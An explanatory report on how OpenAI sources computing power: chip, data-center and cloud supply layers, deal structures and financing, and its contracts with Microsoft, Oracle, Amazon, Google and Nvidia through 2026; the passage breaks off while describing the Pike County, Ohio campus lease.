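# OpenAI's many suppliers of computing power and its planned purchase of Google chips

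## What AI computing power is and how it is bought

In late October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, intends to buy AI chips from Google, a direct competitor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) reported the same within a day. Both stories relied on an unnamed source and gave no terms, and OpenAI and Google declined to comment to Bloomberg.

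OpenAI already gets computing power from many companies, and the purchase would add to that supply. The industry calls this power compute, meaning the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. It comes from accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs), Google designs the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has its own chip, Trainium. An accelerator also needs a server, a building with cooling, a great deal of electricity and staff to keep it running, and a different company may provide each of these.

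### The layers of supply

Most companies that design accelerators do not manufacture them. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design the chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the processors, which are a type of logic chip. Memory makers such as Samsung and SK Hynix supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory on a single base. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes these three inputs, which the research group tracks. It estimates that in 2025 the four designers took more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. That suggests packaging and memory limited production more than logic chips did. A company that adds Google to Nvidia as a supplier gains a second designer but still depends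 on much the same factories.

Server builders then mount the chips on boards and the boards in racks. These builders include Foxconn, Quanta, Celestica and Supermicro, which IEEE ComSoc's *How it works* lists as suppliers to the big cloud companies. One rack of Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, holds 64 chips.

The racks go into a data center, which may belong to a technology company or to a landlord with a suitable building and a grid connection. Several landlords used to mine cryptocurrency and moved into AI because they already controlled large amounts of power. The electricity comes from a utility, on-site generators, or both. Satellite images show both substations and gas turbines at the campus that Oracle and OpenAI use in Abilene, Texas.

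A cloud provider then rents out the working machines. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle do this alongside many other services. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack, are newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators. The AI company is the final user. Some firms fill several of these roles. Google designs chips, owns data centers, runs a cloud and trains its own Gemini models, so it can be both OpenAI's supplier and its rival.

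A deal may cover one of these layers or nearly all of them. A company that rents TPUs in Google's cloud pays a single price for chip, server, building, power and upkeep. A company that buys finished racks pays for the chip and the server and must arrange the rest. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, did both in one order. According to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), the chip company Broadcom sells part of the hardware directly, Fluidstack installs and maintains it in buildings from two former cryptocurrency miners, and Google's cloud rents out the rest. Headline sums for such deals are hard to compare because ten billion dollars buys a different amount of compute when spent on racks than on cloud rental. Outsiders also often cannot tell who is renting what from whom at a given site.

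### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces a model. It passes vast amounts of data through the model and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the output. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to answer users. A training run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, while users expect an answer within seconds.

Training and inference also put different demands on a chip. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides inference into two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the user's whole input at once. This resembles training in that the work runs in parallel and the usual limit is how fast the chip can calculate. In the second, decode, the model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, because each token depends on the one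 before. The limit in this phase is memory, since the chip has to read the model's weights again for every token. It performs only about two arithmetic operations for each byte it reads, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026).

Suppose a model's weights fill 100 billion bytes and a chip can read 5 trillion bytes a second. The chip can read all the weights 50 times a second, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens a second. This takes 10 trillion operations a second. If the chip can perform 5,000 trillion, it is using only 0.2% of its calculating power, and doubling that power would not speed up the answer. Operators reduce this problem by batching, which means serving many users with each reading of the weights, but they cannot make any one user wait too long for a batch to fill.

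For years chip makers handled inference with scaled-down versions of their training systems. In January 2026 Ma and Patterson wrote that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for running language models. Google announced separate chips for training and inference three months later. TPU 8t, for training, has more calculating power and links up to 9,600 chips in one unit. TPU 8i, for inference, has more memory bandwidth and three times as much on-chip memory as its predecessor. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that either chip can do both kinds of work, so the reasons for having separate chips are cost and speed.

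An AI company can therefore train on one supplier's chips and serve users on another's. Inference is easier to spread across suppliers than training, because each running copy of a model needs far fewer chips than a large training run and the copies need not share a building. The obstacle is software, because engineers have written most AI code for Nvidia's GPUs and its programming platform, CUDA. Patel and colleagues judged in late 2025 that Google's tools worked less well for outsiders than for Google's own staff. Adapting a model to a second kind of chip takes skilled people, but the cost does not grow much with the number of chips, so it matters far less to a company buying hundreds of thousands of them than to one buying a few hundred.

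### What a gigawatt measures

Companies announce their largest compute deals in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, which measure how fast equipment can draw electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that 30 GW is about 5% of US generating capacity and half of France's, so one gigawatt is roughly a six-hundredth of the US total and a sixtieth of France's.

A gigawatt of computing power can mean the power that the computing equipment draws or the power that the whole site draws, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Announcements do not always make clear which one applies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of data centers puts whole-site power at 1.2 times equipment power for big operators such as Google and Amazon, and at 1.4 times for others, so a one-gigawatt site holds only about 0.7 to 0.8 GW of equipment. Epoch AI estimates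 a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of equipment ($26 billion for servers and networks, $12 billion for construction and land), but typically $30 billion per gigawatt of site power.

Accelerators account for less than half of the power a data center draws. Epoch AI made a separate calculation for data centers with Nvidia's GB200 systems. For every 1,000 watts the GPUs draw, the rest of the server brings the total to 1,530 watts, network switches and other computing equipment bring it to about 1,740, and cooling and losses bring it to about 2,440.

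These ratios help convert between the number of chips and the amount of power in any TPU deal. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs and that the expansion would bring "well over a gigawatt" of capacity online in 2026. One gigawatt divided by one million chips is one kilowatt per chip. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic may use fewer than one million chips and expects more than one gigawatt. The kilowatt includes overheads, but Anthropic did not specify in the announcement whether these cover only the equipment or the entire site. If they cover the entire site, and if the Nvidia ratios roughly apply to TPUs, the chip alone draws somewhat more than 400 watts.

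Gigawatts are a poor measure of computing because some chips do more work per watt than others. Google says its eighth-generation TPUs deliver up to twice the performance per watt of its older Ironwood chips. The industry still measures capacity in gigawatts, partly because power is often the scarcest input and partly because a site's power supply outlasts several generations of chips.

### How firm a deal is

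News stories use "deal" for arrangements that bind the parties to very different degrees. The table lists them from least to most binding, with an invented AI company, Alder, as the customer.

| Form | What it binds the parties to | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | It states planned terms and does not oblige either side to complete the deal. | Alder and a chip maker announce that they intend to install 2 GW of chips and will negotiate a contract. |
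| Option | The seller must deliver if the buyer asks; the buyer may let the right lapse. | Alder pays $5 million for the right to order 50,000 more chips at today's price until June. |
| Rental contract | The provider must supply computing, and the customer must pay for the agreed amount or term. | Alder rents 10,000 chips from a cloud company for three years at $2 per chip per hour. |
| Lease | The tenant must pay for a building or equipment for a long fixed term, whether it uses it or not. | Alder takes a 100-megawatt data center for 15 years. |
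| Purchase | The buyer pays the price and owns the goods. | Alder buys 10,000 chips in finished racks for $250 million. |

The order is only a rough guide, since a contract's terms can reverse it. A rental contract with no right to cancel may bind a customer more tightly than a purchase order that is easy to cancel. The commitment, which is the amount a contract obliges the buyer to pay or take, is a better guide. A letter of intent for $100 billion may contain no commitment at all. The plan in the October reports does not yet have a place in the table, because nobody has reported any signed document.

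Suppliers often attach financing to these contracts. The simplest form is an equity investment, in which the supplier buys shares in its customer. For example, a chip maker might invest $2 billion in Alder, and Alder might spend much of the money on that company's chips. Critics call such arrangements circular. Patel and colleagues see Nvidia's investments as effectively discounts, which they say Nvidia prefers to lower prices because a price cut would reduce its profit margin and alarm its shareholders.

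With a warrant, shares go the other way, from the chip maker to its customer. A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price, and in chip deals the customer earns it by buying chips. Suppose a chip maker grants Alder the right to buy 10 million of its shares at one cent each once Alder has installed 1 GW of its chips. If the shares then trade at $100, the warrant is worth about $1 billion to Alder. It works as a rebate, and the chip maker's other shareholders bear the cost.

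A credit backstop is a third party's promise to pay if a tenant or borrower cannot. For example, when Alder signs its 15-year lease, a large technology company promises the landlord that it will cover the rent if Alder fails. Such promises are needed because the chips become obsolete long before the lease ends. Patel and colleagues put the useful life of a cluster of accelerators at four to five years, while a large data-center lease lasts 15 years or more and the landlord takes about eight years to recover the investment. A lender to the landlord has to ask who will pay the rent in year seven, when the first chips are obsolete and the tenant is a young company with little credit history. Google provided a backstop for Fluidstack, agreeing to step in if Fluidstack could not pay its rent. The promise costs Google little as long as Fluidstack stays solvent, and it let construction go ahead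 on sites that would house Google's chips.

### Renting a chip or buying it

For most of the TPU's history, outside customers could only rent it. Thomas Kurian, who heads Google Cloud, told investors in October 2026 that Google now also places TPU systems in customers' own data centers (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Buyers get the chips, networking, compilers and system software together, so even those who own a system still rely on Google for the software. Another provider, such as Oracle, can also take the systems and offer them to its own customers.

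Estimates by Patel and colleagues for Anthropic's order allow a rough comparison of buying and renting. They put Ironwood chips in finished racks at about $25,000 each and the rent for one in Google's cloud at $1.60 an hour. A customer that pays for every hour would spend about $14,000 a year, or $70,000 over five years, and would pass the purchase price after some 21 months. An owner must also house and power the chip. At one kilowatt per chip, Epoch AI's construction figure implies about $12,000 for each chip's share of a building, and five years of electricity at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $3,500. The owner's total is then roughly $40,000 before staff, repairs and interest. The remaining $30,000 or so of the rent has to cover those items, Google's profit, and compensation for the risk that a better chip makes this one unattractive within the five years. These are outside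 estimates for an unusually large customer, and the gap could be a good deal narrower for an owner that borrows at high rates or leaves its chips idle.

Control over the chips may matter to a buyer as much as their cost. Google does not have enough TPUs to meet demand, and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of its parent company, has said that Google's own development of frontier models gets priority, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. A rival that rents TPUs through Google's cloud depends on what Google offers when the contract comes up for renewal, but it keeps any chips it has bought and installed.

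In exchange, the buyer must find somewhere to put the chips. Patel and colleagues identified power, more than chips, as Google's main bottleneck in late 2025, and selling chips lets Google supply a customer without finding the electricity itself. OpenAI has been renting Google's chips since 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports* (2026). If it now buys them for its own use, it will need buildings with spare power, or a partner that has them.

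## From one cloud provider to several, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft became OpenAI's partner in 2019 and increased its investment in 2021 and 2023. Microsoft's Azure was OpenAI's only cloud provider until January 2025, according to *OpenAI signs surprise deal with Google Cloud despite fierce AI rivalry*. Microsoft supplied money and computing capacity, and in return could build OpenAI's models into its own products, such as the assistant Copilot.

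The arrangement also meant OpenAI could grow only as fast as Microsoft could install servers. In October 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had begun looking for data-center deals elsewhere because it needed servers faster than Microsoft could supply them. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained in a Reddit question-and-answer session that a lack of processing power had delayed the company's products, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*.

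### The right of first refusal

On January 21, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it was giving up its exclusivity on OpenAI's new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal. Such a right lets OpenAI negotiate with another provider but requires it to offer Microsoft the business before signing. If Oracle offered OpenAI a gigawatt in Texas, for example, Microsoft could either supply that capacity itself through Azure or decline, leaving OpenAI free to sign with Oracle.

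Microsoft could therefore keep any contract it wanted without having to build for the ones it did not want, and OpenAI no longer had to wait when Microsoft was short of capacity. The drawback for OpenAI was that a rival provider might spend months on an offer only to lose the business to Microsoft, which may make some providers bid less eagerly. Microsoft did not specify in its announcement how long it had to decide or how closely it had to match a rival's offer, so outsiders cannot tell how much the right slowed OpenAI down. It did not stop OpenAI from using other providers. Within six months OpenAI had agreed to rent computing from Google's cloud, in a deal completed in May, and had signed its largest contract with Oracle.

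The January terms also allowed OpenAI to build its own additional capacity, mainly for research and for training models. Azure remained the only cloud that could offer OpenAI's API (application programming interface), the service through which other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could now buy computing from several clouds, but it could not sell all its products through them for another fifteen months.

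### Stargate and the Oracle contract

Also in January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate at the White House. They pledged to invest $500 billion in 10 GW of US data centers over four years. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) uses the name Stargate for all of the company's data-center partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave. The developer, chip owner and funder can differ from one Stargate site to the next.

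Oracle's contract is the largest part. In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop 4.5 GW of data center capacity in addition to the site already under construction in Abilene, Texas. In September OpenAI (2025) said the agreement covered "up to" 4.5 GW and valued the partnership at more than $300 billion over five years, an average of more than $60 billion a year. The Wall Street Journal had reported $30 billion a year.

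The lower figure, $30 billion a year, looks too small for the full 4.5 GW, based on Epoch AI's cost estimates. At $30 billion per gigawatt of site power, construction and equipment alone would cost $135 billion. Five years of rent would bring in $150 billion, leaving Oracle little for electricity, staff and interest. The higher figure is more plausible as a price for the whole build-out, but OpenAI presented it as the size of a "partnership" and did not say how much is a binding commitment. SoftBank was not financing any of the capacity in the July agreement, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI and Oracle Confirm $30B Annual Data Center Contract*.

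Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) surveyed the seven US sites in April 2026. The table combines that survey with later reports on three of the sites.

| Site | Developer | Owner of the chips | Planned site power | Latest reported status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW | Six of eight buildings delivered by September, the other two probably running by November |
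| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | Under construction in November |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW | Under construction in September |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | Foundation work in March |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | Foundation work in February |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy, a SoftBank company | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | Steel frame and roof of first building going up in March |
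| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared by February |

The four Oracle sites other than Abilene total 6.9 GW of site power, which is about 4.9 GW of equipment power at Epoch AI's 1.4 ratio of site power to equipment power. This is close to the contract's 4.5 GW, if that figure covers only equipment.

Abilene is the only site where OpenAI has much capacity running. Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, built the campus, and Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists the power developer Lancium and the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure as other partners. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Each of the eight buildings draws about 103 MW for its computing equipment and holds roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight were running by November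 1, 2026, for a total of 824 MW and a capital cost of $31.2 billion.

The evidence for the last two buildings is weaker than for the other six. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six buildings, or 618 MW, to its customer. It gave no date for the remaining two, so Epoch AI projected one from a March satellite image and the time an earlier building had taken. Between 618 and 824 MW was therefore running at the start of November. At 824 MW, Abilene ranks third by equipment power on Epoch AI's list of the world's known AI data centers, after a SpaceXAI site in Memphis and one that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana.

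### What OpenAI cut and what slipped

OpenAI had planned to expand its main campus in Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, but decided to put the extra capacity in other locations. Microsoft, whose lack of capacity had led OpenAI to turn to other providers, took over the adjacent 900 MW site with Crusoe and is now building there.

SoftBank's sites in Lordstown and Milam County have fallen behind the dates OpenAI gave for them. In September 2025, OpenAI expected Lordstown to be operating in 2026 and said the two sites together could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by March 2027. By April 2026, Epoch AI could see no large-scale data-center construction at Lordstown, where future data centers are now banned. It projected that Milam County would not be complete until the end of 2028.

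Electricity has caused trouble at two of Oracle's sites. In July 2026, ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* relayed a finding by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the New Mexico campus could be one or two years late. The campus is to run on Bloom Energy fuel cells, and the problem is getting gas to them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated in September, still projected full capacity for the fourth quarter of 2028, so the two groups appear to disagree about how serious the problem is.

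The power company VoltaGrid had a permit for 709 MW of gas engines at the Shackelford County campus, less than half of what the campus needs. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Texas replaced it in November 2026 with a permit for 620 engines and 2,582 MW. The new permit only allows VoltaGrid to install the engines. Vantage had promised the first building for late 2026, but a tenant's machines are not fully at work until some time after the developer hands over a building.

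These delays have led OpenAI to look for capacity at much smaller sites. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported that both companies were seeking facilities of 20 to 30 MW while their gigawatt projects were unfinished. Such a facility could replace roughly a quarter of one Abilene building's capacity. OpenAI has also kept signing for huge sites, including a 10 GW campus that it leased from SB Energy in August (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

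### CoreWeave, Azure and Amazon

Less is public about OpenAI's other large contracts, because the providers spread the work over data centers that they often do not name.

CoreWeave, one of the neoclouds, built its business on Nvidia's GPUs. The 42neurons newsletter *OpenAI's announced datacenter locations* puts CoreWeave's 2025 contracts with OpenAI at $22.4 billion and says they cover overflow, meaning demand that OpenAI's main sites cannot meet. In September 2025, OpenAI counted its CoreWeave projects toward Stargate's planned capacity but did not list their locations or power. That makes it hard to judge how much of CoreWeave's capacity was running for OpenAI in late 2026, or whether any of it was behind schedule.

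The Azure commitment is more than ten times as large. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft as part of a restructuring that turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. After the restructuring, Microsoft held a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on future contracts. Microsoft seems to have traded that right for one very large sale.

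The companies gave no time period, sites or capacity in gigawatts for the $250 billion. Oracle's contract appears to cost about $67 billion per gigawatt over five years. At that price, $250 billion would buy about 3.7 GW of Azure capacity for five years. Azure's prices may be quite different, and the Azure contract can include services other than accelerators.

The Fairwater data center near Atlanta is one example of how this Azure capacity is organized. The developer QTS built it and leases it to Microsoft, which owns the Nvidia GB200 chips inside. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the equipment draws 636 MW. The site likely provides OpenAI with computing for training. Before it reached that size, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI would be one of its biggest customers. Microsoft probably uses Fairwater too, so 636 MW is an upper limit on what OpenAI gets there.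 The October announcement does not connect the site to the $250 billion.

Six days after Microsoft's right of first refusal ended, OpenAI (2025) announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The contract runs for seven years and covers "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia GB200 and GB300 GPUs, which OpenAI rents in Amazon's servers. OpenAI could use some of them immediately, and the companies aimed to have all the capacity in place before the end of 2026.

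They did not give its power in gigawatts. At Abilene's rate of about 2 kilowatts per GPU, 200,000 GPUs would draw 0.4 GW. At the rate implied by Oracle's contract, $38 billion over seven years would also pay for about 0.4 GW. Amazon's share was therefore probably small compared with Oracle's, though more of it may have been available early, because Amazon's contract called for the whole amount within 14 months, while most of Oracle's sites will not be complete until late 2028.

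In February 2026 Amazon and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to their existing agreement, including 2 GW of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, of which $35 billion depends on certain conditions.

### Selling models through a cloud

The contracts described so far cover computing that OpenAI buys. OpenAI also sells its models through cloud providers, and news reports often call both kinds of arrangement a "cloud deal". OpenAI pays Amazon when it rents servers to run ChatGPT. When a bank that keeps its records on AWS uses an OpenAI model there, the bank pays Amazon and OpenAI earns money from the sale.

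The bank can use the model under its existing security rules and billing, without moving its data. Large companies often promise to spend a minimum amount with a cloud provider in exchange for a discount, and spending on the model can count toward that minimum. An AI company that doesn't sell its models through a customer's cloud provider loses some of these sales to rivals that do.

Azure's exclusive right to the API kept OpenAI's main models off other clouds, but its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reached AWS in 2025. The October 2025 agreement let OpenAI offer products other than the API on any cloud, as well as API access for US national security customers. For other customers, Azure's exclusive right to the API was to last until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches people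 across most kinds of work.

The February deal with Amazon raised questions about how this rule applied. Amazon became the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run teams of AI agents. The two companies also planned to build a service that would use OpenAI's models and remember earlier work, and to sell it through Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models. Microsoft and OpenAI responded in a joint statement that the day's announcements did not change their October terms. It was debatable whether the new service would count as a separate product or as API access under another name.

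On April 27, 2026, Microsoft announced a revised contract under which OpenAI can serve all its products to customers on any cloud. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud and gets new products first, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, at the same percentage but up to a fixed total. The old agreement had tied the end of those payments to AGI. As a major shareholder, Microsoft still gains when OpenAI's business grows on a competitor's cloud.

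Amazon began offering the models the next day, according to *OpenAI brings latest AI models, Codex coding agent to Amazon Bedrock* (Sophia, 2026). OpenAI started with a limited preview that included GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and the coding agent Codex (OpenAI, 2026). A wider rollout followed in June, and the GPT-5.6 family later became generally available at the same prices OpenAI charges directly (Amazon, 2026).

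Google followed on October 21, 2026. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* that Google's cloud customers will be able to buy OpenAI's models in the same catalog as Google's own Gemini models and count the cost toward their existing spending commitments. The offer began as a private preview, with general availability planned within weeks, according to *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI's models are now coming to all three of the largest US clouds. Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried that the deal would not necessarily hurt Gemini, because customers pay Google for data services and security whichever model they use.

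Selling through a cloud and buying from it can overlap. Models sold through Bedrock run on Amazon's own inference system, so their use adds to the load on Amazon's machines. Some of that load falls on capacity that OpenAI has agreed to pay for, since the 2 GW of Trainium is partly meant to serve Frontier and the other joint service. Amazon and OpenAI did not say in their February and April announcements who pays for the chips that handle an ordinary Bedrock request.

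The two kinds of deal are easier to distinguish with Google, because OpenAI agreed to rent computing from Google's cloud in May 2025, about 17 months before Google agreed to sell OpenAI's models. The report that OpenAI plans to buy Google's chips came out six days after the model sales agreement was announced. But OpenAI presented that agreement as a way to give Google's customers access to its models, and it is not evidence of a chip purchase.

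### The same chips in different clouds

OpenAI's move to several clouds at first changed little about the chips it used. Oracle's machines in Abilene, Microsoft's near Atlanta and the servers covered by Amazon's November 2025 contract all run on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI expected the remaining Stargate sites to use more Blackwell chips and later Rubin, Nvidia's next generation.

Having several providers protects OpenAI if one of them builds too slowly, as Microsoft did in 2024. It also lets OpenAI compare what each charges for buildings, power and operation. It offers much less protection against a shortage of Nvidia's chips or a rise in their price, because either would affect Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave at the same time. The providers may even make a shortage worse by competing for GPUs that will all serve OpenAI.

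Until 2026, Google's cloud was the main exception among these clouds. OpenAI began renting TPUs there in 2025, but said soon afterward that it had no active plans to use them in its products (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly plans to buy Google’s TPU chips alongside Nvidia*). The Trainium agreement of February 2026 was the first of these cloud contracts to include a gigawatt-scale commitment to chips from a company other than Nvidia. Oracle, which planned its Stargate sites around Nvidia chips, will begin installing Google's TPUs in its cloud in 2027 (Deutscher, 2026, *Oracle brings Google’s TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations*).

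## Nvidia, from the 2025 letter of intent to the 2026 Ohio campus

OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia's chips through cloud providers, which buy the chips and charge OpenAI to use them. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a more direct arrangement, in which Nvidia would invest in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. They never turned that plan into a binding contract. Nvidia has since reportedly made a smaller investment, and it has agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's lease on a huge campus in Ohio.

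### The letter of intent

On September 22, 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Nvidia (2025) announced a letter of intent to install at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, or millions of GPUs, for OpenAI. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed". The companies planned to deploy the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026 on Vera Rubin, the platform that follows Blackwell.

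Invezz (2026) later described the investment as ten installments of $10 billion, for which Nvidia would receive a significant stake in OpenAI. For each gigawatt, the money would have moved roughly like this:

1. OpenAI, or a cloud company working for it, buys a gigawatt of Nvidia systems and gets them running.
2. Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion and receives OpenAI shares.
3. OpenAI spends the $10 billion on more computing, either by buying Nvidia systems or by renting them from a company that has bought them.
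4. Nvidia records the new sale as revenue, and when the next gigawatt is running it pays the next $10 billion.

A gigawatt of Nvidia systems costs far more than $10 billion. In Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, published in August 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang estimated that filling 4.25 GW with one generation of systems would bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion. That is $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, so each $10 billion installment would have covered 21% to 28% of the price of Nvidia's systems. OpenAI would have needed customers, other investors or lenders to pay the rest, along with the cost of buildings and electricity.

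Nvidia could afford such terms because its products sell for about four times what they cost to make. For the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported a gross profit of $72 billion on revenue of $96 billion, a margin of 75%. If it sold a gigawatt of systems for $40 billion at that margin, its gross profit would be $30 billion. After investing $10 billion in OpenAI, it would still have $20 billion, before research and other expenses, as well as the OpenAI shares.

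### Was the financing circular?

Critics called the plan circular because part of Nvidia's money would come back to it as revenue. Investors usually treat chip sales as evidence of demand, but that evidence is weaker when the seller has supplied some of the customer's money, so Nvidia's growth may look healthier than it is. The same worry has followed Nvidia's later deals with OpenAI. ITdaily's *Nvidia won’t invest $100 billion in OpenAI after all* raised it about the smaller investment that replaced the plan, since OpenAI would spend much of that money on computing clusters with Nvidia chips. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) noted that Nvidia's habit of financing the infrastructure around its chips helps drive demand but has also raised questions.

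If OpenAI got into trouble, Nvidia would lose future sales and part of its investment at the same time, probably while other AI companies were also cutting their orders.

Huang defended the 2025 plan as a good investment in its own right. He said OpenAI would probably become "the next multi-trillion-dollar hyperscaler company", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO bets $100 billion on OpenAI becoming a multi-trillion-dollar company*. (A hyperscaler is a company that runs computing on the scale of Amazon or Microsoft.) If he is right, Nvidia would profit from the shares however OpenAI spent the money. But a good return would not make the chip sales better evidence of independent demand.

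His answer about the Ohio campus, in August 2026, was, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." That is a fair description of the contract, because Nvidia pays nothing toward the lease unless OpenAI defaults. But he did not say where OpenAI would get the money. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement of the lease that it would pay from revenue, cash flow and capital raised from investors, and Nvidia appears to be one of the larger investors.

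The figures support only part of the charge. Under the 2025 plan, some of Nvidia's money would have come back to it, much as if it had given OpenAI a discount of about a quarter in exchange for shares. But Nvidia could not have created $400 billion of demand by investing $100 billion, because others would have needed enough confidence in OpenAI to supply the remaining $300 billion.

### From $100 billion to a reported $30 billion

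The plan began to look doubtful within weeks. On December 2, 2025, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told an investor conference that the companies had not completed a definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). At the end of January, the Wall Street Journal reported that negotiations had broken down after some people inside Nvidia expressed concerns. The Journal relied on unidentified sources, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026).

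Huang responded on February 1, telling reporters in Taipei, "It was never a commitment" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Investment Wasn't 'a Commitment,' Nvidia's Huang Says*, 2026). He said OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion, and Nvidia would consider each funding round separately. He was right that the letter did not bind Nvidia, although many readers of the September announcement had probably taken the $100 billion for a promise. He added that Nvidia would "absolutely" join OpenAI's current round, probably with its largest investment ever (Fortune, 2026).

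Later that month the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was close to buying $30 billion of OpenAI shares in place of the $100 billion plan. The round would raise more than $100 billion and value OpenAI at about $730 billion before the new money, as Il Sole 24 Ore relayed. That would make OpenAI worth at least $830 billion afterward, so $30 billion would buy at most 3.6% of it. Microsoft held roughly 27% after the October 2025 restructuring.

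Nvidia's accounts are consistent with an investment of about $30 billion but do not confirm it. In the six months to July 26, 2026, Nvidia added a net $31.0 billion to its shareholdings in private companies, which the accounts do not break down by company. Only $17.9 billion of this came in the first three months, so Nvidia probably had not paid the full amount by late April and may have paid in stages. At the end of July, it had also committed to another $25 billion of equity investments, in AI model makers among others, and some of that may be for OpenAI.

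Most of the reasons given for the change come from unnamed sources and outside commentators. According to the Journal, Huang had privately criticized OpenAI's business approach as undisciplined and was worried about the company's competition from Google and Anthropic. ITdaily pointed to the complexity of the original deal and its ties to infrastructure. eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* attributes the change partly to the companies never having formalized the plan, which let them replace it without breaking a contract.

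A plain share purchase has advantages for both companies. Under the letter, OpenAI would have received money only as each gigawatt started running, and several of its sites have fallen behind schedule, so a share purchase can get it the money earlier. Nvidia limits its exposure to $30 billion and can decide later whether to invest more. The purchase also doesn't tie each payment to a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. In the same month, OpenAI agreed to use 2 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips.

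Nvidia announced in its November 2026 results that Vera Rubin, the hardware named in the letter, had shipped, but the financing in the letter had not come through. The first shipments fell within the period that the letter gave for OpenAI's first gigawatt. A gigawatt would take several hundred thousand GPUs, however, so the start of shipments does not mean that this capacity was running.

### The Pike County lease

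Nvidia's largest published obligation connected with OpenAI concerns buildings and power. On August 17, 2026, the two companies and SB Energy, SoftBank's energy and data-center developer, announced an agreement for the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI leased the 10 GW campus that month. It occupies the site of a former uranium enrichment plant and surrounding land.

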